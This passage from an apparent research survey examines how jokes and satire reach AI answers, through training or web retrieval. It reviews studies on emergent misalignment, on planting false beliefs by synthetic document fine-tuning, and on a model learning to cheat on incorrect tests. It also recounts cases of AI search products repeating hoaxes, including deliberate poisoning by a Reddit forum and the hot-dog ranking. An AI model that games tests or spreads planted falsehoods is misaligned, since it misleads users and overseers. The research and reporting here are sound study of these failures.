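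Swearing had a milder effect. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten to include swear words. The model became gruff and sometimes selfish, and a few of its answers were nasty, including one that demanded the user track down a woman who had left. But most of its answers fitted the character of someone who swears a lot and means no harm.

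When a user complained of being bored, the model asked, with plenty of swearing, what the problem was and offered to help. An automatic judge gave this reply 0 out of 100 for alignment, despite instructions to ignore profanity. The experimenter read the 75 lowest-rated answers and found far fewer malicious ones than the scores implied. Sarcasm could mislead a judge in the same way, and so could the angry tone that may explain the personality scores after tweet training.

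### Whose voice the sarcasm is in

In most web text, the sarcastic person is someone other than the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests how much this matters. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model called Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people giving advice. When someone told a helpful character not to do something, the character started talking about bees. Dismissive characters talked about crows instead. (The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.)

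In ordinary conversations, the assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. Helpful characters also had more influence than sarcastic ones. But the model had learned both habits, and it mostly copied the sarcastic characters when the researchers instructed it to be sarcastic. Sarcastic text may therefore have little effect on an assistant's usual behavior but still shape what it does when a user asks for a sarcastic character.

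*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when the model itself gives the emotional reply. It starts from a theory in psychotherapy that a person's quick reactions to events come from a few core beliefs about themselves. If models work similarly, training on the reactions alone should instil the belief, which should then affect everything else that depends on it.

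Wu and colleagues used six beliefs in opposite pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o generated about 343 short reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus. The reactions rarely named the belief. For each set of reactions, the researchers trained a separate version of each of ten open models, then gave it a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item had six possible replies, one for each belief. The main analysis covered only kinds of question that were absent from the training data, such as how the person copes or why an event happened.

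Before training, the models chose the reply matching any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, as expected by chance. Afterwards, they chose the reply matching their training 31 to 41% of the time. Training on neutral reactions did not produce this shift. A general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness did not fully explain it either, although models trained to feel unlovable moved further towards feeling worthless than towards feeling unlovable.

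The training affected unrelated tasks too. When they had to answer, models trained on "incapable" reactions got about as many factual questions right as those trained on "capable" ones. But when they were allowed to say "I don't know", they said it about three to six times as often as the "capable" models on questions that both could answer. This tendency is close to a model belief in the sense used so far, since it shows up across many questions and affects behavior. It differs from emergent misalignment, because at most 0.1% of these models' answers to the standard test questions were misaligned.

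In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were presented as another person's thoughts and 11.2 when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. Framing the text as someone else's weakened the effect but didn't remove it, which is also relevant to warnings attached to training text.

Wu and colleagues did not test sarcasm, which could show whether fine-tuning teaches a model the literal meaning of a reply or the belief behind it. The two always agreed in the study's data, but they differ in sarcasm. For example, a model might be trained to respond to a missed bus with "Another triumph of planning on my part," which claims competence although the speaker feels incompetent. If the model learns the belief, a few hundred lines like this should make it say "I don't know" more often. If it learns the literal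 meaning, it should become more confident.

If the belief behind a reply matters, then sarcastic assistants could differ greatly depending on why they are sarcastic. *Open Character Training* (2025) used written principles to train models to be sarcastic. Under one principle, the assistant humorously challenges statements it finds obviously mistaken. This kind of sarcasm depends on caring about what is true, and should be safer to train on than replies written out of contempt for the user.

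The beliefs in Wu and colleagues' study, however, were about the model itself, not the outside world. A model that learns to be self-deprecating from sarcastic replies does not necessarily learn that people should eat rocks.

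## Experiments that tell the model which text to trust

A developer could label satire instead of removing it from the training text. A source label marks a text's origin or reliability, for example with the word "satire" or the name of the website. It restores a cue that was lost when the text was reposted or extracted. The mixture formula implies that a model that uses this cue should give the joke answer little weight when the context calls for serious text.

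Labeling an article as satire in the training data might affect only the model's style, so that it writes mock news when the label is present and ordinary news when it isn't. The label might also keep the model from believing the article's claims, so that it doesn't assert them when someone later asks about them without the label. Experiments show fairly clearly that labels can control style. The evidence on whether they prevent belief is mixed and incomplete, and none of the experiments below used real satire.

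### Labels for toxic text

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, labeled toxic text instead of removing it. They cut their pretraining text into pieces of 2,000 tokens and had an automatic rater score each piece's toxicity from 0 to 1. About 4% of the pieces scored 0.5 or more (the toxic group), and about 35% scored below 0.1 (the clean group). One method put "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic pieces and "toxicity: 0.1" before clean ones. The other used a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both methods left part of each group unlabeled.

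The researchers then had the models continue about 100,000 openings, 25 times each, and counted how many openings led to at least one toxic continuation. When they put the "non-toxic" sentence before each opening, the rate was 61% lower than for an ordinary model. The numerical label reduced it by 54%. Without a label in the prompt, the reductions were only about 7% and 11%, calculated from the published differences. Replacing the toxic pieces with clean ones, without any labels, reduced the rate by 17%. The labels therefore reduced toxicity mostly when they were in the prompt, and did little to change how the models wrote by default.

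Li and colleagues compared both methods with their own approach of adding 4chan posts. On Toxigen, the toxicity score was 22.0 with the numerical label, 19.0 with the sentence and 41.4 for the unlabeled model. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the labels hardly helped, with scores of 28.3 and 30.1 against 31.2. They also raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.71 and 2.73. Prabhumoye and colleagues had found large reductions with openings from Real Toxicity Prompts, though they measured toxicity differently. Li and colleagues say they used the rater's exact score as the numerical label, which may explain its weaker result. In an earlier test on a small model, exact scores had reduced toxicity by 7% and rounded ones by 36%. This wouldn't explain why the sentence also did badly.

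*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) used much finer labels, in a method called conditional training. It put a "good" marker before each sentence or line whose score reached a threshold, and a "bad" marker before the rest. To get acceptable text, the researchers started generation with the "good" marker and prevented the model from writing either marker. They suspected that the model lost some ability because it was unfamiliar with unmarked text, and that leaving some sentences unmarked would help.

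Toxicity is easier to label than satire because it is mostly visible in the wording of a sentence. A satirical article contains many true sentences, and its false ones may look just like news. Changing a model's wording is enough when the developer wants it to stop using slurs, but a model that no longer imitates The Onion's tone could still repeat its claims.

### Web addresses as labels

Every page in a crawl already has an address, which could serve as a label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses text about Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, to show why this might help. That text includes both biographies and the meme "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and ordinary pretraining does not mark which is which.

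For the first 90% of training, they put the website's address before each document but trained the model to predict only the document. They left out the addresses in the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model that had addresses throughout training scored 28.8% on ARC-Challenge when tested without them, against 42.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

With the full method, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% across ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. On TruthfulQA, the test most relevant to false beliefs, adding addresses raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5, but training the ordinary model on the extra 80 billion tokens raised it to 37.8. Each figure comes from a single training run.

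Putting a web address before a question also changed the model's accuracy at test time. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia website, 53.6% when it followed 4chan's, and 54.7% with no address. The model might have learned that the trivia site is more accurate, or only that its pages often contain questions followed by short answers. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses also helped in training, and concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. If so, a model can benefit from a satire label without understanding the word "satire".

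Two follow-ups suggest limits to this approach. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up pretraining but coarse ones made no noticeable difference, so a single "satire" label might help less than the names of individual sites. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated from artificial grammars. Models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, but did about as well when the prompt was longer. Users' questions are usually short and unlabeled, so training with labels could make a model worse at recognizing a brief joke.

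### Labels that protect useful facts

Irrelevant text can also keep a model from learning facts it would otherwise learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies that gave each person details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Because they had invented every fact, they could calculate how much information a model had stored.

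In the main comparison, one-eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, and the model saw each useful fact 100 times. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom the model never saw. This junk cut how much useful knowledge the model could store to about a twentieth. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, the model could store about half as much as it could without junk, even though nobody told it what the token meant. Marking the junk instead, which is closer to what a satire label would do, also worked.

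However, the junk biographies were about different people and did not contradict the useful ones. The experiment shows that a label can help a model use its capacity for the right text, but not that a label can stop the model from learning false claims as fact. Widely copied jokes are also more repetitive than this junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li made the junk repetitive by drawing it from only 1,000 people, it did not reduce useful knowledge at all. A famous joke may therefore take up little capacity, and the model may still learn it.

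### Learning which label to rely on

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can work out from its training data which label goes with accurate text. Implicit meta-learning means that ordinary training changes how much the model later learns from each kind of text, although nobody trained it to do so. The experiment had four steps:

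1. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra.
2. They fine-tuned a model on definitions of these aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. The answers always fitted definitions with the reliable tag, so if xyz was Cleopatra, xyz was a queen. They never fitted definitions with the unreliable tag.
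3. They fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, using the same two tags but no questions or answers.
4. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model's answers followed new definitions with the reliable tag more often than those without it, although nothing in step 3 rewarded this. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name, and it disappeared when they made the tags uninformative in step 2.

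On the direct question about names, the model did better with new definitions that had a third tag it had never seen than with those that had the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that a model can learn to discount a source than that it can learn to trust one.

In a side experiment, the researchers skipped step 2 and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. When they asked for a name, the model was more likely to give one from an "is" definition than from an "is not" definition. This difference did not appear on questions about the person's life, such as where they had lived. So a plain denial may affect what a model says about a claim without affecting what it infers from the claim.

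This setup is very different from satire. The definitions were only a few words long, and in the main experiment each tag appeared only with correct definitions or only with incorrect ones. The Onion's name is a less consistent signal because its articles also contain true statements. The researchers say the effect still needs testing on the kind of data that real language models train on.

### Planting a false claim

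Researchers testing whether labels block belief need a reliable way to create a false belief. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a false claim as true. One such claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers first wrote a description of a world in which the claim was true, including evidence for the claim and its consequences. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. Finally, they mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the combined set, using next-word prediction.

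They measured belief depth, meaning how far a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training, in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the claim survives scrutiny. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
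- **Internal representation:** whether probes of the model's internal activity treat the claim like a true statement.

The first measure is close to the definition of model belief used so far, and the second is stricter.

The researchers planted 24 false claims. The model used all but the most absurd ones in related tasks and usually defended them under pressure. Giving another model more time to reason made almost no difference. Claims put in the prompt instead also affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged.

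Absurd claims were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. Standard probes classified most planted claims as true. Stricter probes could still distinguish most of them from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones, such as false reports of recent events.

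This supports the earlier suspicion that invented stories about particular people are harder for a model to reject than absurd claims about nature. The story about Jo Swinson and squirrels resembles the plausible claims, and the advice to eat rocks resembles the absurd ones. But few jokes get as much consistent coverage as the claims in these experiments. The documents were sincere in tone and agreed with one another, and belief usually appeared only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 of them.

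### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the training text. One stated that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. Another also listed the false parts, and a third said the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan". They also told the model to pretend the claim was true. They always left out the warning or instruction when they tested the model.

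| Added to the training text | Absurd claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three warnings, before documents | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
| Warning that the content is false, in chats | Weaker belief | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, before documents | No belief | Weaker on one demanding test, but not blocked |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | No belief | No belief |

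The models easily identified the documents as false when the researchers asked about them directly, but still learned the plausible claims in them. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain why the warnings failed.

One possible reason is that the fine-tuning put little pressure on the model to keep the claims separate. Every document about cakes recommended 450°F, and few of the ordinary web pages would have mentioned baking temperatures, so using the claim everywhere barely increased the model's prediction error. In pretraining, labeled satire would appear alongside serious text on many of the same subjects, which might make the label more effective, except in a data void, where there is little serious text on the subject.

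The researchers suggest that the instruction to pretend worked because the model could attribute the claim to a role it was playing. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to state the claim only when asked to pretend. Under either explanation, a short notice on a satirical page looks more like the warnings that failed than like an instruction to play a role.

Rewriting the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none also had little effect on how much the models believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on a few tests. In the alias experiment, by contrast, the model had first seen that one tag went with false definitions. A model may need such evidence before a source's name affects what it learns.

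In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They also included documents about true facts, so that the tag would not signal falsehood. Then they put a new false fact in the tag and asked simple questions about it. The original model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag 9% of the time. The model did so 65% of the time after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

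The tag may also have limited the side effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning on a single fact made models worse at this, while the model trained with tags kept most of its ability. This suggests that a model can mostly confine false material to text with a particular label if the label helps it predict thousands of different documents. But this label contained the claim itself, so it gave the model far more information than the word "satire" would.

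### Inoculation prompting

The instruction to pretend resembles inoculation prompting, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad behavior while the prompt asks for that behavior. They then remove the instruction and hope that the behavior disappears with it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this with insecure code, which can otherwise cause emergent misalignment. During training, the prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model rarely behaved badly under its usual prompts.

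The model had still learned the behavior, but the instruction had made it conditional. Telling the model "You are evil" easily brought the behavior back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Conditional behavior might be acceptable for satire, since a developer may want a model that can write like The Onion when a user asks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with incorrect tests, so that the model learned to cheat by passing the tests without solving the problems. Cheating made it more misaligned in general. An instruction saying that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this misalignment, although the model still cheated. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents the model read beforehand could replace that instruction.

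The researchers then trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model adopted this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debates, much as in the tests by Slocum and colleagues. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

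Documents did influence later learning as intended when they linked cheating to ethical views that the model did not already associate with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that adding a new association is easier than overriding an existing one. So articles explaining that a site is satirical might teach a model to say so without changing what it learns from the site's stories. The experiment was about behavior, though, and did not test this.

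### Source names in the prompt

A product can also name the source of a page when it gives the page to a trained model. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. If the same happens with web pages, several reposts of a joke could outweigh one reliable page, even when every page is accurately labeled.

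## Cases in which AI products repeated jokes as fact

In the best-known cases of an AI product presenting a joke as fact, the product had just fetched the joke from the web or received it as input, though some reports blamed the model's training data. The source of the joke affects how quickly the problem can be fixed, because a search company can stop using a page within days, but a claim stored in a model usually stays until the developer retrains it.

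### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are short answers, written by a language model, that appear above the ordinary search results. Less than two weeks later, people were sharing some very odd ones. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* describes several:

- Someone asked how many rocks to eat each day, and the answer was that geologists recommend "at least one small rock a day". This was almost word for word an Onion headline from 2021.
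- Someone asked what color highlighters the CIA uses. The answer was black, which was an Onion joke from 2005.
- Someone asked how to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza. The answer suggested non-toxic glue, apparently because of a Reddit comment about ten years old.

In 2022 The Needling, a satirical site in Seattle, ran a headline in which geologists promised that Mount Rainier, a nearby volcano, would not erupt during the reader's lifetime, "with Possible Exception of Very End". According to GeekWire, Google later used the story in AI Overviews about a possible eruption. The site's founder, Alexa Vaughn, said this lasted a few days before Google fixed it.

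Google published an explanation about a week after the first reports. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any web pages discussed the question seriously, which made it a data void. The Overview linked to one of the few pages that did discuss it, a copy of The Onion's satirical article on the website of a geological software company. The copy replaced The Onion's name, the most obvious cue that the article was satire, with the name of a company with expertise in geology. Google attributed the glue advice to "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums.

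Google also said that AI Overviews were "not simply generating an output based on training data". The language model works with Google's ranking systems, which find relevant pages, and Google built the feature to show only information that top results support. Google had an interest in blaming the web instead of its model, but the link to the software company's page fits Google's account.

A data void doesn't explain every case, though. There is plenty of serious writing about whether Mount Rainier will erupt, and Google's system still picked the joke. Nor does a data void explain why the model repeated the advice about eating rocks, when its general knowledge of digestion gave it some reason to reject it. The product failed to recognize these jokes from the web as jokes, and a system designed to report the top results may give the model little room to disagree with them.

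### Google's fixes and a joke about roundabouts

Google said that it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved the detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get an Overview, and limited the use of satire and humor. It also made less use of forum posts and similar material in answers where they could mislead people, and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of question where they hadn't helped. These changes affect which pages the product uses or when it answers, and can be made without retraining the model, as one would expect if retrieval was the problem.

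After the changes, AI Overviews still repeated some jokes as fact. Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site for a town in Wales, and publishes one fake story every April Fools' Day. In 2020 Black wrote that Cwmbran had set a Guinness World Record for the most roundabouts per square kilometer. TechSpot reports that Black marked the story as a joke a day later, but a more prominent publication had run it as news and refused to take it down. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* gives Black's account that an AI Overview presented the claim as fact in 2025.

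A filter for satirical websites would probably miss this story because Cwmbran Life publishes real news on almost all other days of the year. A second outlet had reported the record with no sign that it was a joke. The claim is also plausible, unlike the advice to eat rocks.

A joke about the pope was even harder to spot. In May 2025 the mathematics and computing blog Computational Complexity correctly said that the new pope, Leo XIV, had studied mathematics, but added an invented title for his undergraduate thesis. Later in the same post, the blogger withdrew that title and gave another false one. A reader then asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether the pope had studied Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics. Gemini replied that his thesis "focused on Rado's Theorem for Nonlinear Equations", according to the blog's *Is Satire Dangerous in the AI-Age?* (2025). One commenter objected that the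 false titles weren't funny enough to count as satire, and the blogger agreed.

### The hot-dog contest

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily a joke could get into AI answers. He spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put him first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. According to his account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Claude may have recognized the joke, or it may never have fetched the page.

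The products sometimes flagged the ranking as a possible joke. After Germain added "this is not satire" to the page, the products seemed to treat it more seriously for a while. He gives no count of the answers before and after, so this is only an impression. If it's right, the models had identified the page as a probable joke but then gave too much weight to the added denial.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the search trend for the topic was a flat line. The topic was another data void, so Germain's page was the obvious result. He also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host of a Scientific American podcast searched for the topic during an interview, an AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops.

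Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article that put her at the top of the hot-dog ranking, but an AI product (Germain couldn't recall which) still named Germain as champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he suggests that his claim had more support because several blogs had repeated it, as had his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, debunking a joke can make the joke easier for a search system to find, and the model then has to identify the page as a correction.

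However, a reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, about the contest after the story had spread. The reader reported that Grok called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and explained that the article was deliberately fake.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Germain is more concerned about companies that publish flattering rankings of their own products for AI systems to find. He also found misleading answers about health and personal finance, so the weakness shown by the joke hot-dog page also affects subjects where people could lose money or get hurt.

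### DuckDuckGo and the joke forum

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The answer came from Search Assist, an optional feature that writes short answers above search results. It gave 7 June as the date of death and repeated invented details about Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly also died of rabies, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), Search Assist cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. The company fixed the result and promised further updates.

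The joke came from r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd claims, hoping that AI products will repeat them. The forum opened in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. One typical post claimed that US food rules classify a vanilla soy latte as a three-bean soup. Many posts falsely claimed that Vance had died of rabies.

Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says that Search Assist took the story from Reddit, but the cited page was the WKNA49 article. The joke seems to have passed from the forum to a page that looked like local news, then to the search engine, losing the forum's name, which was the clearest sign that it was a joke. The news format misled people too. Tom's Guide itself called WKNA49 an "official news channel" that had reported the death as if it were real.

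The wording of the question probably contributed too. The screenshot that spread online shows the search "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes that Trump is dead and names the cause. Serious articles about a living president don't mention a date of death, so this search mostly matches the joke. The question was a data void even though there is an enormous amount of serious text about Trump.

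### Why reports blamed the training data

Data poisoning usually means tampering with the text that a model trains on. Tom's Guide described the rabies case as data poisoning. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-generated entry in a collection of AI incidents, blamed "poisoned training or input data", which could mean either the text the model trained on or the text it was given when it answered. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) described the groups as poisoning the language models themselves and gave DuckDuckGo's search summary as an example. The title of Schneier's post on the hot-dog contest also mentions training data, although the false answers appeared within a day.

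The evidence in the rabies case suggests that the error came from retrieval rather than training. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist looks for relevant web content, generates an answer from it and links to one or two sources. Its answer in this case cited the false article and repeated its date of death. News of the error came out by 25 June, less than three weeks after the article's date, while developers normally take months to collect text, train a model on it and release the model.

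DuckDuckGo doesn't train the main models it uses. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists five models behind DuckDuckGo's AI features, made by Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. At least three of them (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b) came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed, so those three can't have learned the joke from the forum in training.

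The confusion is understandable because the forum has "poison" in its name, its members want to get false claims into AI models, and AI companies do train on Reddit posts. Many people know that chatbots learn from the web, but not that some of them also search it before answering.

The forum's posts could still end up in the training data of later models, but those models wouldn't necessarily treat the claim that Vance had died as true. Their training data would also contain a huge number of sincere reports about what Vance did after the supposed death, and the posts might mainly teach the models what r/poisonai is like. An invented fact about an obscure person would be a greater risk, because little other text would contradict it.

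### Jokes that a product receives as input

AI systems can also repeat a joke that someone has put directly into their input. In July 2023, World of Warcraft players suspected that a gaming site run by Z League was turning their Reddit discussions into machine-written articles. One player posted excitedly about the arrival of "Glorbo", which doesn't exist. SlashGear's *AI Just Got Pranked Into A Mistake No Human Would've Fallen For* reports that the site published an article that same day about players' excitement for Glorbo.

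The post openly stated it was meant to bait an AI-run site, according to TheWrap's *Reddit Baits AI-Driven Website Into Posting Fake News*. Z League's article nevertheless said some players worried that Glorbo would be too powerful, and Z League later took it down. Schneier on Security's *Fooling an AI Article Writer* (2023) quotes the conclusion that the site's listed authors were all fake and that almost nobody was supervising it.

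In this case the source text contained the cue, but the system ignored it or never received that part. The hoax also led to a new article in the style of gaming news that did not mention the joke. While that article was online, a crawler could have collected it for another model's training data.

In a milder case, Meta's AI summarized the comments under a Facebook post linking to a satirical story from The Needling. According to GeekWire, the summary described some comments as humorous and others as "skeptical about the report's claims". The system seems to have treated the story as a disputed news report, although some comments hinted that it was a joke.

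### How to tell the routes apart

The time between a joke and the answer that repeats it is often short enough to rule out training as the source. A model can't have learned a joke in training if the joke was written after the developer finished collecting the data. Leo XIV became pope on 8 May 2025, and the blogger described Gemini's answer on 18 May. No model in use by then could have learned in pretraining what a Pope Leo XIV had studied.

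A long gap between a joke's publication and its repetition is much weaker evidence of where the AI product got it. The CIA joke was almost 19 years old when Google repeated it, so it could have appeared many times in the model's training data, but the search engine could also have retrieved it that day.

Citations help trace a false claim to its source when the cited page contains the claim in similar words, especially if the claim appears almost nowhere else. But a link alone doesn't prove that the answer came from the page. Search Assist, for example, cited an ABC News report that had nothing to do with Trump's supposed death. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. Some of those claims may have come from the model's training, and others may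 be misreadings or inventions.

Changing the page is a more direct test of whether a product is reading it, because editing a website doesn't alter a model that has already finished training. When Germain's edit seemed to change the answers, it suggested that the products were reading his page. A quick fix by the company is weaker evidence. The company may have stopped fetching the page, but it may instead have blocked the question, which would also hide a claim the model learned in training.

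The best way to test whether a model has stored a claim is to ask again with web search off, as described in the first section. Even then, a model that confidently describes a made-up disease may only be guessing from the name. Asking about another invented disease, one that appears nowhere on the web, would help rule this out.

Ordinary users can't turn search off in AI Overviews, because the feature always works from search results. Google lets them hide the AI summary, but that leaves only the web results, with no AI answer to test. However, anyone can download gpt-oss-120b or Mistral Small 3 and question it offline. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the rabies story.

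The table applies the tests to the main cases.

| Joke | Time until the AI repeated it | Other evidence | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rocks | About 3 years | The answer linked to a repost | Fetched |
| Mount Rainier | About 2 years | Google fixed it within days | Probably fetched |
| Glorbo | Same day | The site copied forum discussions | Supplied |
| Cwmbran's roundabouts | 5 years | AI Overviews work from search results | Probably fetched |
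| The pope's thesis | At most 10 days | The subject was too recent for training | Fetched |
| Hot-dog contest | Under 24 hours | Answers seemed to change with the page | Fetched |
| Trump and rabies | Under 3 weeks | The answer cited the false article | Fetched |

### The fake disease bixonimania

The most likely example of a joke learned in training is bixonimania, an eye condition that does not exist. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented it with her team to show students how text from the web ends up in language models. In early 2024 the team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review) about the disease, which was supposedly caused by blue light and discolored the eyelids.

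The papers contained many cues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and named the "Galactic Triad" as a funder. At least one stated outright that all of it was made up.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that several chatbots were already presenting the invented disease as real in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms matched.

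Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, so the chatbot may simply have accepted the name. Others came from questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes giving chatbots only the symptoms. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and brought up bixonimania only after ruling out the more common explanations. This is closer to a model belief than repeating a definition is, because the model uses the claim to solve a problem that doesn't mention it.

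Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result to training, since developers build models on Common Crawl and the team's pages were on the open web. But she also says that chatbots take in live information from the internet and that they picked up the material immediately. The first reported answers came within a few months of publication, which would have been very fast for training but is normal for retrieval. Neither article reports a test with search off, so the April 2024 answers are probably another case of retrieval.

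Models trained since then may well have learned about bixonimania. A peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described the disease as an emerging condition, leaving out the jokes that showed the preprint was a hoax. The preprint server has removed both preprints, but bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page, and many news articles explain the hoax. A recent model could therefore have learned that the disease is real, that it is a famous fake, or both. Asking such a model about tired, pink eyelids with web search turned off would be a good test of what it learned.

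None of the cases above is clearly a joke that a model learned as fact in training. This is only weak evidence that such learning is rare, because jokes that products fetch are much easier to notice. A fetched joke is often new, and the answer links to it. A false claim learned in training might concern an old, plausible story that no one thinks to check.

### How often products repeat jokes

Anecdotes like these can't show how common the problem is. People share the funniest failures rather than the many answers in which a product ignored a joke or explained it. Some users ask strange questions to get a bad answer. Google also says that many of the screenshots shared in May 2024 were fakes, including ones showing advice about leaving dogs in cars and smoking during pregnancy. Once a company has fixed an answer, outsiders can no longer check whether a screenshot of it was real.

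Google found violations of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure doesn't measure how often the overviews repeat jokes as fact, because the policies concern harmful or obscene content, and a false claim about a record for roundabouts would not violate them.

The analysis that Petrova describes has a different weakness, because it would count an accurate summary of a joke as supported. It checked whether the cited page supported each claim, and the republished Onion article fully supported the claim about eating rocks.

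NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims circulating online. The Decoder reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as they gained access to live web search. If we count only the questions they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%. Much of the increase therefore came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have refused. Because NewsGuard chose false claims for the test, we can infer little from the results about everyday questions. The results also don't separate jokes from propaganda.

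In August 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several AI models still gave it misinformation when it asked about fake images, wars and stories about the royal family. Some of these errors came after Full Fact had published articles about the claims, so published corrections didn't reliably prevent them. Full Fact tested false content in general, not jokes in particular.

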